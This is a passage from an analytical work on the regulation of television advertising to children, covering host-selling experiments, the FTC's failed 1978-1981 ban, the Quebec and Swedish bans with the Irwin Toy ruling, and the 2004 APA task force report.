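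Kunkel could not tell whether the older children liked the cereal more because they were confused. The younger children were also confused but did not like the cereal more, and host selling had no measurable effect on how well either group understood the commercial's purpose. An earlier experiment by Charles Atkin, with children aged three to seven, points towards trust as the explanation. Children who saw a Flintstones cereal commercial during *The Flintstones* wanted the cereal more than children who saw it during a Bugs Bunny programme, although they were no more likely to mix up the programme and the commercial. But Atkin relied on the children's memory to measure confusion, and many had forgotten the scene. Better evidence comes from a study of boys aged 8 to 14, who saw a commercial for a model racing car with or without a famous driver. The driver made boys of all ages want the car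 more. The 11- to 14-year-olds understood the commercial's purpose better and were more skeptical of its claims, but this made no difference to how much they wanted the car.

I would not put much weight on one other result that critics of toy cartoons might cite, because it rests on a difference of one child. Among the younger children who watched the Smurfs cartoon and then the Flintstones commercial, eight (47 percent) chose the Smurfs' cereal and seven (41 percent) chose the one they had just seen advertised.

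### The industry's own code

The advertising industry set up its own reviewer, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), in 1974 under the Council of Better Business Bureaus. CARU's guidelines include a version of the host-selling rule and apply to advertisers in any medium, whereas the FCC's rules bind broadcasters and cable operators. When CARU finds that an advertisement breaks its guidelines, it asks the company to change the advertisement and can refer the company to the FTC if it refuses.

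Critics call the code vague and voluntary, and CARU cannot fine anyone. For many years its guidelines told advertisers not to exploit children's imagination unfairly, which is good advice but assumes that everyone already knows what counts as unfair. The FTC replies that self-regulation can be flexible and effective, since an industry body can act faster than a government agency and can deal with practices that no law forbids.

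The FCC made a similar argument in 1974, when it said that self-regulation allowed for adjustments that fixed rules did not. Its experience only partly supports this. Broadcasters did cut their advertising time, and at weekends they cut it by more than Congress later required. But they did so while the FCC was considering its own rules, and ACT complained to the D.C. Circuit that the FCC's chairman had coerced them in private. The court upheld the FCC's decision. After the code ended and the FCC lost interest in limits, advertising time rose again. Voluntary codes probably work best when a regulator is visibly ready to replace them.

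In May 2024 CARU warned companies that its guidelines also cover advertising to children that uses AI, and that it would enforce them. It was particularly concerned about cloned voices, realistic simulated people, and avatars or artificial influencers that talk to children directly and may lead them to think they are dealing with a real person.

### The separation and trusted-figure criteria

Under the separation criterion, selling is unfair if the people it targets cannot tell, while it is happening, that someone is trying to sell them something. A label therefore does not satisfy the criterion if children overlook it, misunderstand it, or can repeat it without knowing what advertisers want. Regulators can test whether an audience recognizes selling by asking its members, as Palmer and McDowell did, although Kunkel's results show that the answer depends a good deal on how one asks.

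Under the trusted-figure criterion, selling is unfair if the seller uses a figure whom the audience trusts for reasons unrelated to the product, and the audience cannot set that trust aside when judging the product. This applies even if the audience recognizes the advertisement. A child who believes a dentist about toothpaste is relying on the dentist's knowledge of teeth, but a child who believes Fred Flintstone about cereal trusts him because he is funny, and the cereal company writes his lines.

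The host-selling rule is much narrower than this criterion. It lets the Smurfs sell cereal to children who love them, as long as the commercial runs during a different programme. The FCC had also stopped mentioning trust by 2003, when it described host selling as a character endorsement that may prevent a child from telling a programme from an advertisement. Under that description, Fred's commercial would be acceptable if a stop sign made the difference clear enough to children.

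Unlike the criterion in *Keppel*, neither of these depends on the price or quality of what is sold.

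## The American attempt to ban advertising to young children, 1978 to 1981

After the FCC refused in 1974 to take commercials out of children's programmes, ACT asked the FTC for a narrower measure, a ban on candy advertising aimed at children. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asked for a similar ban on advertising sugary snacks. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *FTC Children's Advertising*, the petitions covered programmes directed at children and programmes for which children made up at least half the audience. The FTC's staff wanted to go much further, and in February 1978 they produced a 346-page document that appeals court judge MacKinnon said might mildly be called "a provocative staff report". In April the FTC opened a proceeding on whether to ban all television advertising to young children.

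### Three proposals

Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, looks back on the proceeding, which he ran as an FTC deputy director. The staff made three main proposals:

- a ban on all television advertising, for any product, to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand its selling purpose, which at first meant children under eight;
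- a ban on television advertising of the foods most harmful to teeth to audiences with a significant proportion of children aged 8 to 11;
- a requirement that companies advertising other sugared foods to this older group pay for health or nutrition messages to balance their commercials.

The Federal Trade Commission staff thought that the youngest children did not know what commercials were for. Older children did know, but the staff doubted that they could weigh eating a sweet today against needing a filling years later. The staff therefore proposed to ban television advertisements for the worst foods until children were older, and to give children the case both for and against the other foods.

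The FTC also invited comments on milder measures. The American Enterprise Institute's *The FTC and Children's Advertising* (1978) lists four, including health warnings inside commercials, limits on how many commercials children saw, and restrictions on particular techniques and messages, such as host selling or the claim that sugar is fun. Hardly anyone paid attention to these measures once the FTC had mentioned a ban.

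### How a truthful commercial could deceive

A company can deceive people by leaving something out. The FTC had already stopped advertisers from dressing actors in white coats and stethoscopes, because viewers would assume that doctors recommended the product. The advertisers hadn't lied, but they had omitted the fact that the man in the coat was an actor. The staff argued that a commercial deceives a young child in the same way, because it omits the fact that somebody is trying to sell something, which adults can work out for themselves but a four-year-old cannot. The child therefore misunderstands what kind of message it is, even if every claim about the product is true.

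Westen reports how one psychologist imagined a very young child would hear a Frosted Flakes commercial. To the child, Tony the Tiger is a friend who loves the child and recommends the cereal because he wants the child to grow up big and strong. Other experts told the FTC that children aged three to five often believed such characters were real and lived inside the television set.

The FTC staff compared advertising to young children with subliminal advertising, which the FTC and Congress had regarded as a fundamental form of deception because it got past people's cognitive defenses. A young child watching an ordinary commercial has no such defenses, so the staff concluded that the child was being deceived in the same way. Subliminal advertising later turned out to be a hoax, but this does not hurt the argument much, because the argument relies on people's reasons for thinking that subliminal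 advertising would be wrong if it worked.

The comparison with subliminal messages is weaker in another respect. A subliminal message would be designed so that nobody notices it, whereas Tony the Tiger appears in plain view, and a parent watching with the child knows he is there to sell cereal. The child misses the commercial's purpose because of age, which the advertiser can't change. By the staff's argument, no change to the commercial would make it acceptable for young children.

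Opponents found this absurd. In The Advocates' televised debate *Should the Federal Trade Commission Ban Advertising on Children's Television*, the former CBS executive Richard Jencks complained that the FTC would find deception even in the message that orange juice is good for you. Lee Loevinger, a former member of the FCC, said that declaring all advertising to children deceptive was like declaring all sex obscene. Both wanted the FTC to examine commercials one at a time. That would help only if the deception lay in what a particular commercial claims. If it lies in a fact that the audience cannot grasp, every commercial has the same defect.

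A more serious doubt is whether the omission affects what children want. Under the FTC's later definition, an omission is deceptive only if it is likely to affect what people choose or do. A child who wants a cereal because it is sweet might want it just as much after learning that the tiger's recommendation is paid for. The evidence from older children is mixed. In the study of Christmas wishes, understanding and distrusting commercials seemed to protect boys from their influence in November but not by late December.

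The staff claimed that the commercials were both unfair and deceptive. In *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, Foote and Mnookin (1980) criticized the FTC for relying mainly on unfairness, which had fewer precedents and looser limits. They quoted the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who was convinced that children's advertising was "inherently unfair". But Westen remembers deception as a key legal basis of the ban. The distinction became important in 1980, when Congress barred the FTC from basing a children's advertising rule on unfairness.

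### What the staff concluded in 1981

Over three years the FTC received more than 60,000 pages of written comments and held hearings that filled another 6,000. In March 1981 the staff concluded in their final report that children aged six and under cannot understand and evaluate the persuasive message of advertising. *Three Rules and a Constitution* (MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz) quotes the central finding that young children cannot fully understand advertising made for them, "even if they grasp some aspects of it", and so cannot judge it adequately. The staff also found that these children trust commercials indiscriminately and do not understand that persuasion involves bias.

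The Supreme Court of Canada later used this finding in a case about Quebec's ban. Since their 1978 proposal, the staff had lowered the age from under eight to six and under, and had moved from selling intent towards persuasive intent. Persuasive intent is harder to understand, so the age should have gone up. The lower age probably reflects caution about the evidence.

The staff called children's advertising a "legitimate cause for public concern" but recommended that the FTC end the rulemaking because they could find no workable remedy. Warnings and explanations would not help, since a child who cannot understand a commercial is unlikely to understand a notice about it. The only remaining option was a ban, and the staff could not find a way to limit one to advertising aimed at children six and under.

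### One programme or twenty-four

Any ban had to specify which broadcasts it covered. The obvious method was to set a threshold and ban advertising during any programme where young children made up more than a certain share of the audience. The staff counted children aged two to six towards this threshold.

With a threshold of either 50 or 30 percent, the ban would have affected only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, which was among the most admired children's programmes on the air. Westen thought it would be ironic to struggle for three years and then publish a regulation about one programme.

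A threshold of 20 percent would have covered 24 network programmes, most of them on weekend mornings. But Beales reports that young children did only 13 percent of their viewing then, so they would still have seen commercials during most of the rest.

The ban would also have applied to many people who did not need it. If a programme with five million viewers just met the 20 percent threshold, one million of them would be six or under. The other four million would be older children, teenagers and adults, to whom the staff's reason for the ban did not apply. The problem would have been somewhat smaller for programmes with a larger share of young children, but there were not many of these. A lower threshold would have covered more of what young children watched, but also more people who understood commercials. According to Jencks, the programme that the most children watched had for years been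 *All in the Family*, a prime-time comedy for adults.

Audience data would have given much stronger support to a ban meant to protect all children under 12. In *An Analysis of Exposure to Non-Network Television Advertising*, Beales (1978), an FTC staff economist, studied local commercials for the agency. He took one week in each of four months of 1977, matched the advertising on about 260 stations with audience figures, and multiplied the minutes of advertising by the number of people watching. In May, children aged 2 to 11 received 57.8 percent of their exposure at times when they made up at least a fifth of the audience, compared with 13.3 percent for everyone older. For times when children were at least half the audience, the figures were 23.3 and 2.3 percent. A ban based on an audience threshold could therefore have removed a good deal of the local advertising that children saw and fairly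 little of what older viewers saw.

The staff could not use this result, because their argument covered only children of six and under, who watched much the same television as their older siblings. Beales also compared the kinds of product that younger and older children saw advertised. The correlation between what children aged two to five saw and what those aged six to eleven saw was above 0.99, so advertisers did not show any set of products mainly to the youngest. Even for the commercials most concentrated on children, those under 12 accounted for less than half of the exposure, at 43 percent for toys and 46 percent for sugared cereals.

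Broadcasters also pointed out that advertising paid for children's programmes, and that a ban based on audience share would take the most money from the programmes young children liked best. Westen privately thought the FCC could require stations to carry such programmes without advertising, but the FTC had no power to promise that. The public may have been willing to accept the loss. Joan Gussow, a nutritionist who supported the ban in the televised debate, cited a survey in which 60 percent of respondents wanted advertising to children to stop even if it meant many fewer children's programmes.

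The staff also considered banning advertisements "aimed at" young children, wherever they appeared, but could not decide how to define "aimed at". If the definition depended on the advertiser's intent, a cereal company could say that its commercial was meant for eight-year-olds, and the FTC would have trouble proving otherwise, since the same commercial appealed to younger children too. If it depended on the effect, the ban would apply to whatever young children watched. The staff ran into this second problem when they tried to define programmes aimed at young children. The most popular programme among them was *I Love Lucy*, so a definition based on what they watched would have banned advertising during that show but not during the Saturday cartoons.

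By 1981 the proposed ban also faced a constitutional obstacle. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that the First Amendment gives some protection to advertising, partly because consumers benefit from the information. Westen considers it a sufficient answer that deceptive advertising has no such protection. But a commercial that deceives a five-year-old may inform the parent watching with them, and the ban would have kept it from both. MacLeod and colleagues think that once the staff admitted they could not design an effective ban, a court would have had enough reason to strike one down.

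### Raisins, candy and tooth decay

The two proposals about sugared foods failed for different reasons. They had looked like the safer part of the plan because the danger was physical and the head of the Food and Drug Administration had asked the FTC to act. But the staff first had to specify which foods the proposals covered.

The staff had trouble defining even candy. When they tried to define it by chocolate content, they found a Swedish study that seemed to link eating chocolate with less tooth decay. Sugar content was not a good guide either, since decay also depends on how often people eat a food and how long it sticks to their teeth. Dried fruit and potato chips turned out to be among the worst foods for teeth. A ban based on harm to teeth might have prohibited commercials for raisins while allowing them for soda. The staff concluded that scientists had no accepted method of ranking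 individual foods that was good enough to support a government rule.

The staff also had to show that the commercials did harm. They had compared sugared foods with cigarettes, arguing that many commercials together could do damage that one could not. But the FTC had said in its 1964 cigarette rule that candy was different, because cigarettes were harmful even in small amounts. To show that candy commercials damaged teeth, the staff needed evidence that they led children to eat more sugar overall, since a child who only switches from one chocolate bar to another is no more likely to get cavities. The staff found little evidence that television advertising increased the consumption of sugared foods, and inconclusive evidence about its effect on children's ideas of nutrition. The third proposal failed for the same reason. Westen still believes that soft drink commercials shaped children's attitudes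 to nutrition, but he concedes that the staff could not prove it.

Loevinger and Jencks, who opposed the rule, said that people ate more sugar in Sweden and the Soviet Union, where television carried no advertising, than in the United States. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of commercials, because those countries differed from America in many other ways.

None of this counts against the first proposal, which covered toys as well as sweets and did not depend on tooth decay. If every commercial deceives young children, then commercials for harmless products deceive them too. But by putting all three proposals into one proceeding, the staff made it easy for critics to treat the whole plan as an attempt to control what children ate.

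### The national nanny

On March 1, 1978, before the FTC had formally proposed anything, the *Washington Post* said in an editorial that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". It argued that the FTC was really trying to protect children from their parents' weaknesses, and parents from their children's wailing. In a lecture after leaving the chairmanship, Pertschuk (1981) described how politically damaging the editorial was because it came from a liberal newspaper rather than an advertising lobby.

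The industries that opposed the rule raised $16 million to fight it, about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget. Makers of cereal, candy and toys joined broadcasters and sugar companies, as did cigarette companies, which did not advertise to children on television but thought they would be next. A court disqualified Pertschuk from the proceeding for bias after he gave a speech about children's advertising. An appeals court reversed the decision, but he withdrew anyway.

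In the spring of 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly shut down. Congress then passed the FTC Improvements Act, which barred the agency from adopting a rule in this or any substantially similar proceeding on the ground that the advertising was unfair. Riegel (1981) recounts in *The FTC in the 1980's* that funeral directors, insurers and other businesses the FTC had investigated were also lobbying to restrict it, and that several of them succeeded.

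The law left deception as the only possible basis for a ban. That December the FTC also set out the three-part test of unfairness that it still uses. Until then it had asked, among other things, whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". Unlike the new test, the old one allowed for the view that taking advantage of a child's ignorance is wrong in itself. MacLeod and colleagues doubt that the FTC would have limited itself in this way without the fight over children's advertising.

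After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, the ban no longer had enough votes on the Commission. The FTC ended the proceeding in the autumn of 1981. Its official explanation, in the *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* (1981), was that continuing might not resolve the complex issues or produce an effective remedy.

### Politics or overreach

Westen believes the FTC had identified a real problem and gave up "primarily for political reasons", although he admits that the practical difficulties were serious and that the staff had not solved them. He thinks the staff should have proposed one remedy at a time instead of uniting every possible opponent.

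Beales thinks that the proposal was a gross overreach and that Congress reacted accordingly. He argues that parents can deal with cereal commercials, and that by 2004 this was easier than ever. Between 1980 and 2003, the share of American households with a video recorder rose from 1 percent to about 92 percent, and the share with cable television rose from 20 percent to about 70 percent, so parents had many more ways to find programmes without commercials.

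Westen replies that if parents really make the decisions, it is odd that companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising to children. He also objects that Beales's argument would make it acceptable to deceive any child who has a parent. The second reply is better. Jencks had already answered the first by saying that advertisers do expect children to influence their parents, but that parents don't have to give in.

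The dates give some support to Westen's account of why the proceeding ended. In the spring of 1978, the American Enterprise Institute's article pointed out that young children were rarely, if ever, a majority of any programme's audience. The staff knew then that any line would be imperfect, but thought the FTC could use its discretion to draw one. Three years later they decided that it could not. They had better figures by then, but Congress had also just punished the agency, which probably made them less willing to defend a rough rule.

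But given the audience figures, young children would still have seen most of the same commercials even if a braver FTC had adopted the 20 percent threshold. Politics may explain why the staff stopped looking for a better rule, but there is little sign that they were close to finding one.

Beales argued in 2004 that television audiences were still too mixed for such a ban to work. FTC staff later found that the advertising children saw was more concentrated on children's programmes in 2004 than in 1977, so this may have been less true than he thought. However, their figures were for ages 2 to 11, and the ban's rationale covered only the younger half of that group.

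### A sound criterion and a mixed audience

The first proposal rested on the criterion that selling is deceptive if the people it targets cannot understand that they are being sold something. This applies the separation criterion to an audience for whom nothing the seller adds, such as a label or announcement, can make the purpose clear, so the only remedy is not to advertise to them.

When the proceeding ended, the staff still believed that children of six and under did not understand commercials. Nobody had shown otherwise, and the problems with raisins and tooth decay had no bearing on the question. The ban failed because a television station sends the same commercial to everyone watching, whatever their age.

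Audience thresholds can work when the protected group is larger. American alcohol companies agreed not to advertise where more than half the audience was under 21, and later lowered the limit to 30 percent. Beales considers this a success and attributes it to the size of the group, since people under 21 make up a large part of many audiences and children under seven almost never do. Protecting a small group requires a way to distinguish its members from everyone else. Broadcasters in 1981 had no way to do this, but some AI services now attempt it by estimating each user's age.

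## The bans in Quebec and Sweden

A ban on advertising to children took effect in the Canadian province of Quebec in the spring of 1980, while Congress was curbing the FTC. Section 248 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act forbids commercial advertising "directed at persons under thirteen years of age". The FTC's staff considered a similar rule for advertisements "aimed at" young children but gave up because they couldn't define the phrase. Quebec's legislators addressed this problem by listing what a court should consider.

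### The product, the presentation, and the time and place

Under section 249 of the act, courts deciding whether an advertisement is directed at children must consider its context, particularly the nature and purpose of the goods, how the advertisement presents them, and when and where it appears. No single factor is decisive. An advertisement may be directed at children even if it runs in a programme or magazine meant for adults or for a mixed audience.

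Suppose a company makes a toy robot for six-year-olds. Its commercial, which runs on Saturday morning, shows two boys and the robot defeating a cartoon villain. All three factors point to children, so the commercial is illegal. The company then makes a second commercial in which a mother explains what the robot costs and how long the batteries last, and runs it during the late news. The robot is still a child's toy, but the company is now addressing parents, so the commercial is probably legal. If the company instead ran the first commercial during the late news, it would have a weaker defence than it has for the second, because two of the factors would still count against it.

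A commercial for a cereal that the whole family eats is harder to classify by its product. A commercial in which a father talks about fiber, shown during an early evening quiz programme, is probably legal even though many children will see it. If a singing cartoon squirrel replaces the father and invites viewers to play a game, the commercial is probably illegal, although the product and time slot are the same.

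The Office de la protection du consommateur, which enforces the ban, publishes a guide for advertisers. The agency has used 15 percent as a rough threshold, and expects toy advertisers to avoid programmes with a larger share of under-13s in the audience. Because Quebec counts everyone under 13, this threshold covers far more programmes than those the FTC's staff considered.

The ban covers all media, and Lexpert's *What are Québec's advertising laws?* says it applies to everyone involved in making and running an advertisement. Its drafters were thinking of television and print, but *Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky* (Larose, 2013) explains that it applies equally to websites and direct marketing.

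Quebec's ban has large exceptions. Option consommateurs' *Advertising* lists shop windows, displays, packaging, children's magazines and advertisements for children's shows. A company may therefore appeal to children on its packaging in a way that it could not in a broadcast. The regulations still restrict the techniques advertisers use in these exempt places. For example, an advertiser may not exaggerate what a product does, or directly urge a child to buy it or to ask someone else to buy it.

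### "Per se manipulative"

Irwin Toy asked the Quebec courts to strike down the ban. It lost at trial and won on appeal, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989).

All five judges agreed that the ban restricted freedom of expression. The majority held that any activity meant to convey a meaning is expression, including a toy commercial. But Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits on the freedoms it guarantees. Quebec had to show that its aim was pressing and substantial, that the ban served the aim, that it restricted expression no more than necessary, and that its harmful effects were in proportion to its benefits.

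The majority described the ban's aim as protecting children from manipulation. To defend the ban, Quebec relied heavily on what the FTC's staff had concluded about young children in their 1981 report, although the staff's own proposal had been dropped. The majority thought the report gave a sound basis for concluding that television advertising directed at young children is "per se manipulative", because it promotes products by convincing "those who will always believe".

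This is close to a pure process account of manipulation. The advertising was manipulative because the advertiser was trying to persuade an audience that could not evaluate it. The judges did not need to find that the toys were a bad bargain or that a particular commercial was false.

On its own, that reasoning would also make some harmless messages manipulative. A public service announcement that tells four-year-olds to brush their teeth also sets out to convince those who will always believe, and hardly anyone would call it manipulative. The difference is presumably that the announcement serves the child's interests, while the toy commercial serves the company's, whether or not the child benefits. Quebec's law reflects this distinction by covering only commercial advertising. The judges' argument therefore depends on a conflict of interest as well as on the child's credulity. Young children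 also probably do not always believe. They are very trusting, but a child who has already been disappointed by a toy may not believe the next commercial for it.

The staff report covered children aged six and under, and the Quebec appeal judges who struck down the ban thought it did not justify banning advertising to older children. The Supreme Court majority noted that the other studies in evidence found that children come to understand advertising as well as adults do at some age between seven and adolescence. A legislature has to set the age limit somewhere, and the majority would not replace a reasonable choice with its own.

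The majority also deferred to the legislature on milder remedies, such as the broadcasters' code that applied in the rest of Canada. It accepted that less intrusive options existed, but it would not read the social science evidence narrowly or insist that a legislature pick the mildest form of protection for vulnerable people. It also noted that toy companies could still advertise to parents.

Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, dissented on whether the ban was justified. He thought nobody had shown that advertising put children's welfare at risk, and that a total ban below an arbitrary age was disproportionate. He would have struck down the ban even if some children had been harmed, and called it "a small abandonment of a principle of vital importance". He observed that people who try to restrict expression often claim to be helping those whose access to information they limit. His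 examples included churches that kept the scriptures out of the languages people understood, and opponents of women's education.

These comparisons don't work well for a four-year-old. The people who were denied scriptures and schooling could have judged what they read for themselves, but the case for Quebec's ban is that young children can't judge a commercial that way. McIntyre has a better point about a 12-year-old who knows what commercials are for and would like to hear about a new game.

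The two sides also disagreed about what Quebec had to prove. The majority thought it was enough to show that advertisers took advantage of children's credulity. McIntyre wanted evidence that this left children worse off, as an inclusive account of unfair influence would require.

### Sweden's ban and the age of 12

Sweden's ban covers only television advertising. Its broadcasting law prohibits commercials whose purpose is to attract the attention of children under 12. In the mid-1990s the rule applied in practice to one channel, TV4, which reached 98 percent of Swedish homes and was the only terrestrial channel with commercials. The current broadcasting act, passed in 2010, contains the same rule.

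Companies that wanted the ban lifted demanded proof that advertising harmed children, and some said research had shown that it benefited them. Sweden's consumer agency asked a sociologist, Erling Bjurström, to find out what the research showed. His *Children and television advertising* (1994) reviewed more than fifty studies, most of them American.

The studies gave ages from two or three to 12 or 13 for when children understand what commercials are for. Bjurström traced most of the disagreement to methods and definitions. The lowest ages came from studies in which a child watched a cereal commercial and then chose between a picture of a mother buying cereal and one of a child watching television. A child can choose the right picture without understanding much. Studies that required children to explain the purpose of commercials in words gave much higher ages.

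Findings on the simpler task of telling commercials from programmes also depended on the research method. Researchers who watched for changes in children's attention when a commercial came on reported that children could tell the difference early, perhaps from surface signs alone, while those who interviewed children reported that they learned it later. Some children can make the distinction at three or four, most by six to eight, and almost all by 10.

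Children take longer to understand the purpose of advertising. Bjurström concluded that most have a basic understanding by eight to 10, but that one can be fairly sure most have a fuller understanding only around or after 12. In an American study from the 1970s, researchers found a full understanding in 4 percent of children aged five and six, 15 percent of those aged eight and nine, and 38 percent of those aged 11 and 12.

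The right age limit for a ban depends on how much one thinks children should understand before companies may advertise to them. Experiments cannot settle that, and these figures do not support 12 in particular. A limit of about 10 would be enough if children need only understand selling intent, but 12 is too low if they need the full understanding measured in the American study, because most 11- and 12-year-olds did not have it.

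The review also described an experiment in which children aged four to seven watched Fred Flintstone and Barney Rubble say that a cereal tasted "chocolatey enough to make you smile". When asked why they wanted the cereal, two-thirds of the children mentioned the chocolate taste, three-fifths said that it would make them smile, and more than half said that Fred and Barney liked it. The children seem to have taken the joke about smiling literally and treated the paid endorsement as a friend's opinion.

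The evidence about what advertising does to children's wishes was less clear. Experiments usually found a sizeable effect, but the children in them typically chose a prize straight after seeing it advertised, with no parent to refuse. Surveys usually found a small effect, and friends, parents and experience of the product often mattered more, but surveys could not separate cause from correlation. Bjurström found almost no reliable evidence on long-term effects. He thought that research could inform a decision about a ban but that politicians also had to consider the ethics. The consumer agency took the same view in its foreword and called the issue one of "ethics and morality". This defence of the ban is more candid than one based on proven harm, but it is less likely to persuade somebody with different ethics.

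### Commercials from London

Swedish children could also watch TV3, a satellite channel that broadcast in Swedish from Britain and carried commercials for children. In 1993 the publisher De Agostini advertised a children's magazine about dinosaurs on both TV3 and TV4. Each issue came with one piece of a model dinosaur, so a child needed the whole series to complete the model. Sweden's Consumer Ombudsman took the company to court under both the ban and the general law against misleading marketing.

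In 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden could not apply its ban to the broadcasts from Britain. A European directive already contained rules on television advertising to children and made each country responsible for the broadcasters based there. Checking TV3's commercials against Sweden's stricter rule would add a second control, which the directive did not allow. Sweden could keep the ban for its own broadcasters, provided that Swedish courts found that it did not unjustifiably disadvantage imported products. De Agostini argued that it did, because television was the only effective way for a newcomer to enter the Swedish market.

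The ombudsman could still use the law on misleading marketing against De Agostini, as long as this did not stop the broadcasts from reaching Sweden. He could therefore object if the company misled people about the cost of a complete dinosaur, for example, but he could not object to it advertising a dinosaur to six-year-olds. The ban then applied to TV4 but not to its competitor, so advertisers had a reason to take their money abroad.

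### Did the bans change what families bought?

Quebec's ban had the same weakness, since American stations reached many homes in the province. Researchers have used this to study the ban, because French-speaking children mostly watched French-language television, where the ban applied, while English-speaking children saw many more American commercials.

Marvin Goldberg compared the two groups in a study that Bjurström discusses. The more children watched the American stations, the more children's cereal they ate and the more toys they asked their parents for. This fits the view that commercials increase demand, but the groups also differed in language, culture and income, any of which could affect what families eat for breakfast. In Norway, a researcher compared children at two nurseries in similar towns, only one of which received satellite television with commercials. Parents in that town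 seemed to feel more pressure to buy things, but the study included only 25 children.

The economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis made a more careful comparison, using surveys of household spending on fast food from 1984 to 1992. If the ban worked, it should have had the most effect on French-speaking families with children in Quebec. Dhar and Baylis compared these families with households without children, English-speaking households in Quebec, and households in neighboring Ontario, which had no ban.

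The method is called a triple difference, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that in a given week 30 percent of French-speaking Quebec households with children buy fast food, and 25 percent of those without children do, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the gap among English-speaking households in Quebec is 13 points, the French-speaking gap is 8 points smaller. Some of that may reflect a cultural difference unrelated to the ban, so the researchers make the same comparison in Ontario. If the French-speaking gap is 2 points smaller there, the remaining 6 points are the estimated effect of the ban.

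Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban reduced spending on fast food by US$88 million a year. Families affected by it were less likely to buy fast food in a given week, but those that did spent about as much as they otherwise would have. One would expect this if commercials mainly prompted children to ask to go to a restaurant.

The study's main weakness is that its data begin four years after the ban took effect. Dhar and Baylis could compare groups of families living under different conditions, but could not see whether French-speaking families in Quebec changed their habits in 1980. If something else set the French-speaking families with children apart, such as where restaurants opened, the estimate of the ban's effect would wrongly include its effect too. The estimate could also be too low, because English-speaking children in Quebec must have seen fewer commercials than they would have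 without the ban.

I think the study is fairly convincing evidence that advertising to children sells fast food. In 1981, the FTC's staff had been unable to show the same for sugared foods. The study does not show that the advertising was manipulative, since honest information can also increase sales and manipulative commercials can fail to.

### Drawing the line by audience

Both bans treat selling as illegitimate if it is directed at an audience that the law presumes unable to evaluate it, whatever technique the seller uses. A Quebec court considers how an advertisement presents the product only to decide whom the advertisement is aimed at. A cartoon squirrel, for example, is evidence that an advertisement is aimed at children, but it would be acceptable in a commercial for car insurance, which is aimed at adults.

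This makes the rule relatively clear, so a company can usually tell before it spends any money whether it would be advertising to children. Regulators don't have to show that a particular child was confused, that the product was a bad bargain or that anybody was harmed. Sellers also can't get around the rule by inventing a new technique, as the Senate committee in 1914 worried they would with lists of forbidden practices. Mixed audiences are still a problem, but less so than for the FTC's staff, because a company that addresses parents may advertise even if children are watching.

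The drawback is that the rule treats very different cases alike. It forbids a plain, accurate commercial that tells 12-year-olds about a new chess set but allows one that preys on the insecurities of 13-year-olds. It also treats a four-year-old, who may not know what a commercial is, the same as a 12-year-old who could explain it. And it provides no way to separate good methods from bad ones where advertising to children remains legal, so Quebec had to write rules about technique for packages and magazines.

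## The psychologists' report of 2004 and the dispute over it

The lawmakers of Quebec and Sweden presumed that young children cannot evaluate advertising. In February 2004 a task force of six American psychologists concluded that research had since established this for children under seven or eight. *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004) called television advertising aimed at these children inherently unfair and urged the government to restrict it.

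The American Psychological Association (APA) had set up the task force in 2000, after critics inside and outside the profession objected to psychologists helping companies advertise to children. Its members included Dale Kunkel and Edward Palmer, who had run experiments on host selling and network separators, so the two were reviewing some of their own work.

### From telling commercials apart to allowing for bias

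The task force first considered whether children can tell commercials from programmes. Most children under four or five cannot do so reliably, even when a separator comes between them, and may describe a commercial as if it were a scene from the show. Slightly older children can, but they rely on surface features, explaining that commercials are shorter or funnier.

Wilcox and colleagues adopted an account by the communication researcher Donald Roberts, in which an adult who notices a commercial takes four things into account: the source has different interests from the viewer, the source intends to persuade, persuasive messages are biased, and biased messages must be interpreted differently. On this view, children have a mature understanding of advertising only when they can take all four into account.

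Most children under seven or eight can't understand persuasive intent, because they have trouble with other people's points of view in general. In one study, six-year-olds asked to describe themselves in a way that would get them picked for a team could not make themselves sound like good choices. In another, preschoolers acting out scenes with Sesame Street characters understood buying well before they understood selling. Seeing more commercials does not seem to help, since children who watch a lot of television understand persuasive intent no better than others their age.

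The last step of the argument is about fairness. American policy has long required advertisers to make commercials recognizable to their intended audience, so that people can take the source into account. Young children cannot do that, however clearly the advertiser labels the commercial, so the task force concluded that advertising to them is "by its very nature exploitative".

The FTC's staff had reasoned similarly in 1978. Their ban failed partly because very few programmes had an audience with a large share of young children. By 2004 this had changed somewhat, because cable television had channels for children and advertisers would pay for smaller audiences. The task force therefore proposed restricting advertising only during programmes whose viewers are mainly eight or younger, and accepted that children would still see commercials elsewhere.

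The age limit is the weakest part of the argument. Most of the studies tested only whether children understood selling intent, and Wilcox and colleagues admitted that researchers had rarely tested when children begin to expect bias and allow for it. A limit of eight is probably too low if advertising is fair only to people who can do everything on Roberts's list. If understanding selling intent is enough, the right age depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

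### What children say advertisements are for

In 1973 Scott Ward and Daniel Wackman interviewed children aged 5 to 12 about the purpose of commercials and sorted them by cognitive ability. They put 53 percent of the five- and six-year-olds and 41 percent of the seven- and eight-year-olds at the lowest level. Children at that level tended to understand persuasive intent poorly, which Ward and Wackman thought was because they couldn't see things as the advertiser does. But nearly half of the youngest children were above that level, so age is only a rough guide to what a particular child can do.

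A 1997 meta-analysis of 23 studies supports the same conclusion. It found a correlation of 0.37 between children's age and their understanding of advertising's intent. Squaring that figure shows that age accounted for roughly 14 percent of the variation in understanding. The task force complained that the analysis mixed studies of selling intent with studies of persuasive intent.

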